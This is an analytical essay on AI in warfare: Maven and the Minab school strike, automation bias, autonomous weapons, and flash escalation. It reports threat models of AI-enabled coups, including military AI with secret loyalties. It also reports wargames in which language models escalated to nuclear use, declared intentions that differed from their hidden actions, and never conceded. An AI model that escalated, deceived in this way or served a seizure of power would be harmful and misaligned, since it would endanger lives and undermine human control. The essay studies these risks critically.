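The United States used AI to choose targets on a large scale in its 2026 war against Iran. The main tool was the Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir. Maven combines satellite images, intercepted signals and other intelligence on one screen. Senior officials cited in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) said it identified priority targets and helped choose the weapons. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

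Two American Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school and its grounds in Minab, in southern Iran, on 28 February 2026, killing more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Other counts go up to 175. The Pentagon has not published its investigation, so most of what is known about how the school became a target comes from anonymous officials who took part in the inquiry.

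The school stood on land that had been part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard compound, and years earlier US intelligence had correctly classified the site as military. Builders then walled the school off from the base. A satellite image from 2018 shows painted walls and a football pitch. An American analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main database that informs targeting. So when planners fed possible targets into Maven, the school was listed as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and the software included it among the recommended targets for the first day.

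After that the site went through the usual stages of review, which traditionally involve intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders. Staff had once needed hours to prepare lists of proposed targets, but for this attack Maven condensed much of that work into several minutes. Officials told the newspaper that some personnel at Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East, had expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear why they expected this, but people who believe the software has checked the data have less reason to check it themselves.

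Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had also cut the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams, whose job was to look for civilians, by roughly 90%, and Central Command's own team went from ten people to one. At ten minutes per target, ten people could have reviewed 1,000 targets in about 17 hours. One person would have needed a month of ordinary working days. Nobody from these teams reviewed the Minab site, partly because commanders had chosen not to involve them. The Los Angeles Times reported that such a review might not have raised the alarm. Still, the school's painted walls were visible from space, and Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) notes that the school had its own website.

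### How much blame belongs to the software

Former military officials told the news site Semafor that humans, not AI, were to blame for Minab, because people had supplied Maven with outdated data. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. These arguments have considerable merit. Staff working by hand from the same database would have found the same false entry, and people also make fatal mistakes when they work more slowly. In August 2021, an American drone crew in Kabul followed the wrong car for hours before a strike that killed ten civilians.

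Military Times reports that Maven recognises objects correctly only about 60% of the time. That is poor for a targeting tool, but it probably has little to do with Minab, where the false information was in the database before the software analysed anything.

Reports differ on the role of Claude, the AI model that Anthropic supplied for use in Maven before the company's dispute with the Pentagon became public. The Decoder says Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* concludes that a chatbot like Claude apparently did not play a decisive role in selecting the school. Both could be right, since a model can rank a long list of targets without having added any particular building to it.

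The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran examined the decision to strike, not the software, and in September 2026 it found reasonable grounds to believe that the attack on the school was a war crime. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the school building was the intended point of impact, so a stray missile doesn't explain the deaths. The mission said the United States had failed to verify the target properly and had acted recklessly, knowing there was a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building. The White House and the State Department rejected the findings.

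The UN's account differs from the Pentagon officials' in one respect. The mission said American planners had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site (The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*), while the officials emphasised the building's old classification. Planners may have had both, but checking whether a commander is present is different from checking what a building is used for. Only the full investigation could show which piece of information mattered more.

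That investigation was nearly complete for several months before the US midterm elections of November 2026. Hegseth's advisers planned to withhold the report until after the vote at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, while the Pentagon officially said the inquiry was still under way.

The evidence that bad data put the school on the target list is fairly strong. Nothing published shows that software decided by itself to attack the school, as The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* also points out. The case against Maven is that it helped planners move through targets faster than they could check them, and that some planners trusted it to do the checking. That explanation is plausible and comes from people close to the inquiry, but they have not released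 the evidence that would show how much difference a slower process would have made.

### Experiments on automation bias

Laboratory studies can hold the data constant and change only the advice, which is impossible in war. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) is one of the largest, with a representative sample of 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants did an identification task in a national-security setting with help from a decision aid. The researchers varied whether the aid was a human or an AI, and whether they described it as highly competent or less so.

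People with the least experience of AI were slightly more likely to distrust the algorithm. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they understand. The difficulty of the task and the description of the aid also affected the answers. If soldiers behave the same way, a short introductory course could make them trust targeting software more. But the participants were ordinary adults with no military career at stake, and their answers put no lives at risk.

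Colin Holbrook and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, studied a task closer to a decision to use force. More than 500 people acted as drone operators across two experiments. They saw a quick series of pictures of enemies and civilians, then had to say whether one of the pictures showed an enemy or a civilian. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, and participants could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

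When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their answer in most cases, even though the researchers had warned them that it could be wrong. Their accuracy fell from about 70% before the advice to about 50% after it, which is no better than chance. In the first experiment, it made no difference whether the robot was physically in the room or on a screen. Making the robot look more human increased trust modestly in the second experiment.

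These participants formed their own view before they heard the robot's answer. The officers who reviewed Lavender's lists saw the machine's answer first, which probably makes disagreement harder. However, the task was designed to be difficult, and participants had almost no evidence to rely on. A trained analyst with ten minutes and a set of photographs should do better, but an officer with 20 seconds and a name on a screen is much more like Holbrook's participants.

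Trained crews have also made this kind of mistake in combat. Kahn and colleagues' case studies include incidents in US Army and Navy air defence. The best-known accident of this type happened in March 2003, when an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado and killed both men on board. The system had classified the aircraft as an incoming missile, and the crew, who had very little time, believed the classification.

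### When software leaves more time for checking

Buyers of these systems reply that software can improve human judgement by taking over the slow work. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) accepts that AI could give commanders a clearer picture of a situation and help them make better-informed decisions. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, says that the tools do hours or days of work in seconds and that humans make the final decisions about what to attack and when.

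He may well be right about the time saved, but the number of wrongful strikes depends on how an army uses that time. Suppose staff need three hours to prepare a target by hand and ten minutes to check it, so that 100 targets take about 317 hours. If software cuts the preparation to five minutes, the staff could use the same 317 hours to check each of the 100 targets for just over three hours, or keep the ten-minute check and get through almost 1,270 targets. Suppose also that 10% of the targets are errors, and that a three-hour check catches 90% of them while a ten-minute check catches half. The longer checks would leave one wrongful strike, and the longer list would leave about 63.

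In the first 24 hours of the Iran war, commanders used the software's speed to hit more targets because they wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before Iran could respond. Commanders will have the same reason at the start of most wars, so an army that promises to spend the saved time on checking targets probably has to fix the length of the check before anyone asks for 1,000 targets within a day.

The law also supports careful checking, because it requires attackers to take feasible precautions. If software does three hours of an analyst's work in five minutes, it becomes more feasible to examine a recent photograph of the target properly. An army using such software would have a weaker case for saying that it had no time to check.

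Longer reviews will help only if reviewers use information that the software did not. At Minab, a current satellite image would have helped far more than a second look at the database. The screen should also show the age of each record, so that an analyst who reads "military compound, last checked ten years ago" knows the description may be out of date.

Kahn and colleagues think training, design and better procedures can reduce automation bias. One useful procedure would make reviewers write down their own judgement before they see the software's, although Holbrook's results suggest this won't be enough by itself. Another would make rejecting a target as easy as approving one.

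Software can also look for errors. After Minab, Palantir added a function to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that it had already caught some anomalies. That is encouraging, but the source is unnamed and there are no figures for what the function missed. The function could also make the original problem worse, because some staff had trusted Maven to spot stale data when they had no clear reason to, and the new check gives them a reason.

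An army could test its reviewers by slipping targets it knows to be wrong into the queue, much as airports insert pictures of guns into the images on baggage scanners. The share that reviewers reject directly estimates c, the proportion of wrong targets they catch. The army could also check whether c falls at three in the morning or when the number of targets doubles. The test is inexpensive and does not require an army to reveal anything about its targets, so a government that says its officers exercise real judgement over every strike could publish the result.

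## What is lost when wars can be fought without soldiers

A government that fights with soldiers has to get them to kill and has to justify their deaths to its public. Autonomous weapons could free it from having to do either. In February 2026, Monsignor Daniel Pacho told the Conference on Disarmament on behalf of the Holy See that when such weapons become the combatants, moral judgement and the burden of responsibility disappear, "dangerously lowering the threshold for conflict" (reported by the Catholic news site Crux, 2026).

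### The political cost of a country's own dead

American support for the wars in Vietnam, Iraq and Afghanistan fell as American casualties rose. *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* (Walsh and Schulzke, 2018) uses a standard bargaining model to explain why weapons that spare soldiers might make war more attractive. Because both sides expect losses in a war, two states in a dispute can usually find a range of deals that both prefer to fighting. If the expected losses fall, the range shrinks.

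Suppose states A and B both claim a territory, and A has a 60% chance of winning all of it in a war (the figures are invented). A's losses in the war would equal 20% of the territory's value, and B's would equal 10%. A then prefers any deal that gives it more than 40% to war, and B prefers any deal that leaves A with less than 70%. If uncrewed weapons cut A's losses to 5%, A will hold out for at least 55%. An offer of half the territory, which would have prevented war before, is no longer enough.

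The same weapons may also raise B's cost of war, because they are accurate. If B's cost rises to 25%, the range is 55% to 85%, as wide as it was at the start. War is then no more likely than before, but B has to give up more to avoid it. The model therefore leaves open whether such weapons cause wars, but it suggests that their owners will demand more.

A piloted drone already keeps its operator safe, so autonomy adds little to this effect in the air. It would matter more on the ground, where armies still need infantry to take and hold territory.

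The safety of a country's own forces can also weaken legal limits on war. The US War Powers Resolution of 1973 gives a president 60 days to end hostilities that Congress has not authorised. In 2011 the Obama administration continued its air campaign in Libya past that limit. It argued that the operation did not count as hostilities, partly because Americans were in so little danger. The Trump administration argued much the same in 2025 to justify continuing its strikes, mostly by drones, on boats it accused of carrying drugs.

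### What experiments on voters found

The evidence about voters is more mixed. In a June 2014 poll about the Islamic State, 56% of Americans favoured drone strikes and 43% favoured attacks by crewed aircraft. That September, 71% favoured air strikes in Iraq but only 39% would have sent ground troops. Polls like these don't show whether people prefer drones because they spare pilots or because they seem more accurate.

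Walsh and Schulzke randomly assigned Americans to read one of several mock news stories about a planned attack. The stories differed only in whether the attack would use a drone, a crewed aircraft or ground troops. Drones got more support than ground troops among both Democrats and Republicans. The difference was moderate, about as large as the effect of telling people that an attack would probably succeed. Respondents expected far fewer military casualties from drones but did not think drones more effective, so the safety of the operators probably explains most of the preference. In one of the experiments, drones got no more support than crewed aircraft, which suggests that many people object mainly to sending in ground troops.

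Another experiment tested for moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when failure has milder consequences. Respondents considered a risky mission that had peaceful alternatives. Support was no higher when the mission used drones, although it should have been if drones made people reckless. Respondents wanted to try the peaceful option first, whichever weapon the mission would use.

Walsh later cast doubt on his own main result. People who learn that the government has chosen drones may infer something about the mission, such as that the area is too dangerous for troops. In *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force*, McDonald and Walsh (2020) removed that clue in three new experiments by leading people to believe that the weather had determined the choice. Support for drones and support for ground troops no longer differed.

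That counts against the claim that voters become keener on war when their own soldiers are safe. But these experiments measure how people react to one story about one attack, whereas support for the wars in Vietnam and Iraq fell over years as the deaths added up. Uncrewed weapons might have little effect on the decision to start a war and still remove much of the pressure to end it. The American drone campaign fits this pattern. Strikes rose sharply in 2008, when the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan were losing support. Barack Obama, who had promised to bring troops home, then expanded the strikes in Pakistan.

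The experiments were also about drones with human pilots. People seem to dislike autonomy itself. Fully autonomous lethal force was the least popular military use of AI in the nine-country survey by Jungherr and colleagues. A government that switched to autonomous weapons might therefore lose some of the support it gained by sparing its troops.

Voters care about foreign deaths too. The political scientists Johns and Davies ran four survey experiments in the United States and Britain and found that support for military action fell whenever civilian deaths were higher. Walsh and Schulzke found that people who had read that a weapon was accurate were more upset when it killed civilians. This reaction was weaker when the aircraft had a pilot, even though the story said the enemy could not attack it. So wars without soldiers could make the public more sensitive to civilian deaths, provided the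 public hears about them. Soldiers' families know when they have lost someone, but a government can easily say nothing about a strike in a remote district abroad.

### The case for sparing soldiers

The philosopher Bradley Strawser argued in 2010 that an army that can achieve a just aim without endangering its soldiers has a duty to do so, because nobody should order people to take unnecessary risks. His argument is hard to dispute in the case of Ukraine, which is short of soldiers and did not start the war. It would also be strange to keep soldiers in danger so that their deaths will put voters off fighting.

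Safer weapons might also make it easier to stop massacres, as Zack Beauchamp and Julian Savulescu have argued. After 18 American soldiers died in Mogadishu in October 1993, the United States was reluctant to take on another African mission and sent no troops to stop the genocide in Rwanda the following spring. Belgium withdrew its peacekeepers after Rwandan soldiers murdered ten of them. A government might have intervened if it could do so without risking its soldiers, although it is difficult to see how armed drones would have stopped people killing their neighbours with machetes across an entire country. Fear of casualties isn't the only obstacle. In Walsh and Schulzke's experiments, humanitarian missions got less support than any other kind, whatever the weapon.

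A country may also find it easier to accept the loss of a machine. When Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike and said killing an estimated 150 people would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. In wargames that the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg published in 2022, players who lost a drone retaliated less than players who lost a crewed aircraft.

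These benefits are real, but an aggressor gets them too. Casualties also restrain some governments much less than others. Russia has kept fighting in Ukraine despite hundreds of thousands of dead and wounded, so being able to wage war without losing soldiers would probably loosen the political limits on democracies more than on dictatorships.

### Soldiers who refused, and policemen who did not

Soldiers can refuse to kill, and some refusals have saved lives. On 16 March 1968, American soldiers killed several hundred unarmed villagers at My Lai in Vietnam. Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot, landed between the soldiers and a group of villagers and told his crew to fire on the Americans if they started shooting. He got about a dozen people out, and his complaints to his superiors helped end the killing.

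In August 1991 hard-line Soviet officials tried to seize power in Moscow. They wanted Alpha Group, an elite KGB unit, to storm the parliament building, where Boris Yeltsin was holding out, surrounded by thousands of supporters. Alpha's officers looked at the crowd and refused, and the coup soon collapsed. Most accounts of the refusal come from the officers themselves, who had good reason to tell it that way once the plotters had lost, but the assault never took place.

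In May 1989, Xu Qinxian, the general who commanded China's 38th Group Army, refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. A court martial sent him to prison for five years, and other officers took over his army. Soldiers killed hundreds of people, and perhaps many more, when they cleared the city in June. Refusal is a much weaker check when a ruler can give the order to someone else.

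Leaders who order a massacre can often find enough people to carry it out. On 13 July 1942 Major Wilhelm Trapp told a battalion of about 500 German reserve policemen that they had to kill the Jews of Józefów, in occupied Poland. He added that any of the older men who did not feel up to it could step out. About a dozen did. The others rounded up the inhabitants and shot roughly 1,500 of them that day.

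In *Ordinary Men* (1992), the historian Christopher Browning reconstructed the massacre from the men's post-war interrogations. He estimates that 10 to 20% of the men assigned to the firing squads eventually got out of shooting, and that at least 80% continued. Those who stopped faced no serious consequences, so fear of punishment doesn't explain why the rest went on. Browning gives most weight to conformity, because a man who stepped out left the shooting to his comrades. Other historians put more weight on hatred of Jews.

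Many of the policemen came back shaken. Conscience had saved very few people in Józefów, but the men's distress was enough of a problem that their commanders arranged for fewer of them to kill by hand. In later operations the battalion mostly cleared ghettos and forced people onto trains to the Treblinka death camp, while auxiliaries from other units did much of the shooting. Commanders using autonomous weapons would not have to manage such distress at all, because no one would have to kill by hand.

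### Why a ruler would need fewer accomplices

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that autocracies today are limited in how repressive they can be because they need people to carry out their orders, and there are often limits to how inhumane people will be. Automated forces would have no such limits. He worries about too few "fingers on the button", so that one person or a handful could run an army of drones without anyone else's cooperation. His warning includes democracies, because tools that need so few operators could get around the safeguards that stop a government from turning its army on its own citizens.

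A ruler who needs fewer people to use force is less likely to be refused. Suppose he needs 20 commanders to crush a protest, and each has a 5% chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 obey is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. If automation reduces the number to three, the chance rises to about 86%. Real commanders watch each other, and one refusal can spread or frighten the rest into line. But a ruler who needs only three people can also pick the three most loyal, so the real advantage of automation is probably larger than calculated here.

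In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), written for the research group Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe how this could lead to a seizure of power. They are mainly concerned about heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies. A president might insist that military AI systems obey him personally. He could demand the same of his generals, but they can change their minds when he orders something monstrous. Somebody who builds the systems, or tampers with them, could give them a secret loyalty that nobody notices until the armed forces depend on them. Or a small group could keep the most capable AI to itself and use it to plan and carry out the takeover.

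Plotters would not need to automate a whole army for this. Davidson and his colleagues point out that coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep the other forces from intervening. A modest number of automated units in the capital might therefore be enough.

All this is a forecast. Amodei imagines swarms of millions or billions of drones controlled by AI systems far more powerful than today's, whereas most drones in Ukraine still have pilots. Such an army would still need people to make and maintain the machines and to run the power stations that charge them, and those people could go on strike. But a technician who replaces batteries does not have to look at a crowd and decide whether to shoot, and he may never learn what a particular drone did. He seems unlikely to refuse as readily as the officers in Moscow did.

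Amodei says these weapons have been key to Ukraine's defence and would likely be key to Taiwan's, and he does not conclude that democracies should do without them. He wants democracies to be stronger than autocracies in military AI. His company supplies AI for defence, so he has a commercial interest in that position. But his argument about accomplices gives the company's customers a reason to limit what they buy.

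### Fear, anger and the 2006 survey in Iraq

Ronald Arkin argues that autonomous weapons could be more accurate than soldiers. He also has a good reply to anyone who relies on human feeling to restrain killing in war, which is that fear and anger cause many war crimes. A robot doesn't have to protect itself, so it can hold its fire until it has confirmed its target, and it will not take revenge for a dead friend.

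Arkin supports this with a 2006 survey of 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines in Iraq, carried out by a US Army mental-health team. About one in ten admitted to mistreating civilians by hitting or kicking them or damaging their property unnecessarily. Only 47% of the soldiers and 38% of the marines agreed that they should treat civilians with dignity and respect, and 17% of all respondents agreed that they should treat every civilian as an insurgent. 55% of the soldiers and 40% of the marines said they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent civilian.

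Respondents with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to report mistreating civilians as those with low levels, and those who had lost a member of their team were also more likely to do so. Anger may not have been the cause, since troops who saw the most fighting were probably angrier and also had more opportunities to mistreat people. Still, the answers are hard to reconcile with the idea that soldiers' consciences reliably protect civilians. The true figures may well be worse, because people tend to under-report their own misconduct.

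My Lai partly supports Arkin's argument, because the company that carried out the massacre had lost men to mines and booby traps in the weeks before. Józefów does not support it, because nobody had attacked the policemen, and Trapp himself wept that day. They killed because their government had decided on the massacre. Arkin's argument is strongest for crimes that soldiers commit on their own initiative, but it barely applies to massacres that governments order, which have killed far more people.

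Autonomous weapons feel no rage, but they also lack mercy. As a volunteer in the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell had a chance to shoot an enemy soldier who was running along a trench, half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. The law would have allowed Orwell to shoot, but he did not, partly because the man was holding up his trousers. Programmers could write a rule that protects half-dressed soldiers, but somebody would have to think of it beforehand, and an army would have no obvious reason to want it.

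Soldiers do sometimes spare people in this way, but nobody knows how often. The American army historian S. L. A. Marshall claimed in 1947 that no more than a quarter of infantrymen fired their weapons in combat, and writers still cite this as proof that people are reluctant to kill. Later historians found no good evidence that he had collected the data.

### Whether a machine could refuse

Arkin's solution to unlawful orders is software he calls an ethical governor. It would check each planned attack against rules drawn from the laws of war and block the weapon if the attack broke them. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose that military AI systems should follow the law and refuse to help with a coup, and that governments should use several independent systems so that nobody can corrupt all of them at once. Amodei suggests oversight that may involve branches of government other than the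 executive.

A working governor would be more reliable than conscience. It would have stopped every shooter at Józefów, whereas conscience stopped at most a fifth. But Trapp's superiors would never have installed one. The government that gives the orders usually controls the software too, and a weapon without a governor attacks whatever fits its instructions.

Even a well-meaning army would have doubts about software that can refuse unlawful orders, because it could wrongly refuse a lawful one in the middle of a battle and get the army's own soldiers killed. Commanders will therefore want to be able to override it. If they can do so on their own authority, the software won't stop a commander who is determined to break the law.

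If ten thousand soldiers receive an unlawful order, some may refuse, but ten thousand copies of one program will probably all refuse or all obey, and whoever controls the updates can change which they do. Who approves updates to the program is therefore at least as important as the rules it follows. An army that takes the risk of a coup seriously would not let the people who command the weapons approve those updates.

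### Police and border forces

The law on policing is much stricter than the law of war. A soldier may shoot an enemy combatant who is asleep, but a police officer may use lethal force only as a last resort. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) warns that if states develop anti-personnel autonomous weapons, they may end up using them in law enforcement, which would likely be incompatible with human rights law.

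Police can't decide in advance that everyone who matches a description may be killed, as soldiers facing an enemy can. A target profile might describe a man holding a knife, but whether officers need to shoot him depends on whether he is calming down and whether they can step back and keep talking to him.

In July 2016 the police in Dallas, Texas, used a bomb-disposal robot carrying explosives to kill a gunman who had shot five officers dead. Officers steered the robot and set off the charge. San Francisco's board of supervisors voted in 2022 to let the police use robots for lethal force in extreme cases, but reversed the decision about a week later after protests. Both cases involved robots under human control, but they suggest that the police will want autonomous ones once they exist.

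Borders have a longer history of automatic killing. East Germany expected its border guards to shoot people who tried to flee to the West, but it could not fully trust them. More than 2,000 guards fled too, and commanders sent men out in pairs so that each could watch the other. In the early 1970s the government began fitting the border fence with SM-70s, devices that fired metal fragments along the fence when someone disturbed a wire. It eventually installed tens of thousands. Unlike a guard, an SM-70 could not defect or deliberately miss, but wild animals also set it off. The government removed the last of them in 1984. By then they were an embarrassment in its dealings with West Germany, which was lending it money.

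A modern version would use cameras in place of the wire. South Korea has tested a sentry gun, the SGR-A1, that can detect people in the zone between the two Koreas. Officials have said a soldier must approve each shot, although early descriptions mentioned an automatic mode. That zone has very few civilians. At most other borders, the people crossing are migrants and refugees, whom guards may stop and arrest but may not shoot for crossing.

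The laws of war do not apply when police send drones against a crowd in peacetime. A treaty that only spelled out what those laws require of autonomous weapons would therefore not cover the domestic repression that Amodei describes. The ICRC has proposed a clause that goes further by prohibiting, "in all circumstances", autonomous weapons that a person's presence can trigger.

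## How automated forces could escalate a conflict too fast to stop

A government needs time to back away from a fight. If two opposing forces have both set their weapons to return fire without waiting for orders, a mistake by one could grow into a battle before either government hears of it. Chinese scholars use the term battlefield "singularity" for the point at which combat moves too fast for people to keep up, and some Americans call it "hyperwar", according to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2021). CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* mentions "flash wars" among the risks that analysts expect from military AI. In November 2026 the Holy See warned the CCW's members that unforeseen interactions between opposing algorithms could set off rapid, uncontrollable escalation, according to Vatican News.

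### From a false signal to a battle

Suppose countries A and B dispute a strait, and both keep ships and armed drones there. One of B's patrol boats switches on a new radar. One of A's drones mistakes it for a missile battery's targeting radar and sinks the boat, because its settings permit self-defence. B's software traces the attack to one of A's ships and fires at that ship. A's software detects the attack and strikes B's launchers, and B's remaining launchers fire back. After the first drone's error, every weapon correctly identified something that had just attacked its own side. None of the officers watching knows yet that a patrol boat's radar set off the exchange.

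Even simple software could escalate a conflict too fast for people to stop. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that people can lose control because of AI far below superintelligence, and they list feedback loops and too little reaction time among the causes.

How far the fighting grows depends on how hard each side hits back. If A answers every attack with a times as much force, and B with b times as much, then after k rounds with one reply from each side, an attack of size s has grown to

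s × (ab)^k

Suppose two sides, A and B, each answer an attack with 1.2 times as much force (the figures are invented). After ten rounds, or 20 replies, an attack on one boat has become a strike on about 38 targets. At 30 seconds per reply, that takes ten minutes. If staff officers need six hours to prepare each reply, it takes five days, which gives the two governments time to telephone each other. If B answers with only 0.8 times as much force, each round multiplies the force by 0.96 (1.2 × 0.8) and the fighting slowly dies down, even though A still hits back harder than B hit it.

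Many weapons need more than thirty seconds to reach their targets, however fast their software is. A drone that flies at 150 kilometres an hour takes 40 minutes to cover 100 kilometres. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese think tank, says that missile defences and cyber defences work at machine speed, while loitering munitions and large swarms are slower and leave time for people to take part. The danger of a ten-minute war is therefore greatest where forces are already close together or attack each other's computers.

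Speed can also escalate a crisis before anyone fires. RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020), a commentary by the defence researcher Burgess Laird, argues that a state facing autonomous weapons will fear a sudden and perhaps decisive attack, and so feel pressure to strike first. Once fighting starts, a government might slow its attacks to make room for talks, but weapons programmed to exploit every tactical opportunity could respond to the lull by attacking harder.

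In Laird's most worrying example, NATO sends swarms against air defences and command posts in Kaliningrad, a Russian territory on the Baltic, to help drive back an invasion. Russia's nuclear forces rely on some of the same networks, so Moscow might use nuclear weapons while it still can, believing that NATO is trying to disarm it. This danger doesn't depend on speed, and crewed bombers could cause the same misunderstanding, but autonomous weapons would increase the risk by making such attacks more effective.

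### The flash crash of 2010

People who worry about flash wars often compare them to the American stock market crash of 6 May 2010. That day, an investment firm's program began selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. According to the regulators' inquiry, the program set its pace by the volume of trading, regardless of price. High-speed trading programs bought the contracts and rapidly resold them to one another. That raised the volume, so the first program sold faster. The Dow Jones index fell by almost 1,000 points, about 9%, with most of the drop happening within minutes. Later researchers have disputed how much the first program mattered, but nobody ordered a crash or designed a program to cause one.

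An automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange where these contracts traded paused trading in them for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and the market recovered most of its losses that afternoon. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices.

The market crash helps explain how automated forces could start to escalate a conflict, but it is a misleading guide to how the escalation would end. The exchange could stop all the traders at once, and nobody gained a lasting advantage from a five-second halt. Two enemies have nothing between them that can stop both at once. If one side stops and the other does not, the other can keep attacking for those five seconds while the first holds its fire, and the side that is winning has little reason to stop at all. Nor can anyone reverse the sinking of a ship afterwards, as an exchange can cancel a trade.

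An army can still build circuit breakers for its own forces. It could let weapons shoot down incoming missiles automatically but require an officer's approval to attack the ship that fired them, or limit the number of strikes before further ones need approval. This keeps one side's multiplier in the formula low. Rivals can also agree in advance on how their machines should behave near each other. After a wargame about American and Chinese uncrewed vessels and aircraft, a CNAS report urged Washington to lead in writing rules to prevent collisions between them, according to Breaking Defense.

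### RAND's wargame

RAND, an American research institute, tested some of these ideas in a wargame for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). The players fought a future conflict in East Asia in which China, the United States and American allies all had large automated forces. RAND reports that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation.

In the Sasakawa Peace Foundation's account of the moves, China followed its AI's advice and sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port, which baffled the Americans. When the blockade failed, Chinese forces attacked shipping and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship, then shot down uncrewed aircraft that were hunting their submarines. The Americans and Japanese responded by sinking a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths. China fired missiles at both fleets, which withdrew with damage and casualties.

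No move in this sequence clearly happened too fast for a person to stop. The blockade caused trouble because the other side could not tell the purpose of the AI's actions. The attacks on uncrewed craft seemed low-stakes to the side that made them, but they led to an attack on a crewed one. RAND's claim about speed may rest on details that the account leaves out. This was a single exploratory game whose human players had to imagine what the machines would do, so it can show how a crisis might develop but not how likely that is.

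RAND also found that players changed the level of autonomy on their weapons to signal resolve. Giving up some control can make a threat more believable because the other side has less reason to hope that whoever made it will reconsider. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz that suggest automated nuclear threats may be more credible for this reason. A government could therefore deliberately remove the pause for human judgement during a crisis.

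### Losing a drone and losing a crew

Machines could also make retaliation weaker. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. The two incidents differed in other ways, so Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, designed an experiment that varied only the aircraft.

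He divided 28 people with military experience into seven teams and gave each team 30 minutes to plan a response to a scenario in which an invented country had shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft over the territory of an American ally. Four teams learned that the aircraft was a Predator drone, and three learned that it was a crewed aircraft whose four crew members had died. None of the drone teams recommended military strikes, and one agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator." All three of the other teams recommended strikes.

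Seven teams is a small sample, but the result is unlikely to be luck. If three teams would have chosen strikes whatever the aircraft, random assignment had a 1 in 35 chance of putting exactly those three in the crewed group. Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 American officers. On average, they chose milder responses to losing a drone than to losing a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot in the scenario had survived.

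The participants were all American, and there was no opposing team to respond to their moves. The drones were also remotely piloted, so the study provides little direct evidence about weapons that choose their own targets. It suggests that b in the formula could fall below 1 when the losses are machines. But the restraint came from people who talked for half an hour and joked about sending the enemy a bill. Software set to return fire at any launcher will do so whether or not anyone died, unless someone has programmed it to distinguish the two cases.

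Lin-Greenberg found in another wargame that milder retaliation also makes drones more tempting to shoot at. He expects more frequent but generally less intense conflicts, according to Boston University's *The Remote Revolution*. RAND's game shows how such conflicts could still turn deadly, since the attacks on uncrewed aircraft came just before the first deaths.

### Language models in charge of nuclear weapons

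Researchers have also had language models play national leaders. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate simplified conflicts. The same year Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne's summary, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and were strongly affected by the wording of the scenario.

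Kenneth Payne, of King's College London, ran 21 games between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, each playing the leader of a nuclear power. Every turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons or went further in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. No model picked any of the eight options that involved a concession, however badly it was losing. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

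GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so the time limit may not explain the whole difference. The result is still a reason for caution about any adviser, human or software, tested only in slow crises.

A language model playing a president differs from a weapon in the field, because a loitering munition does not calculate how backing down would hurt its country's reputation. These models were also playing a game with a winner, in which no one actually died. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* objects that such simulations "offer limited insights into real-world escalation dynamics", which seems right if the aim is to predict how often wars would turn nuclear. The results matter more for software that advises commanders. Researchers are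 still testing this, and *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) extends the tests to arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons.

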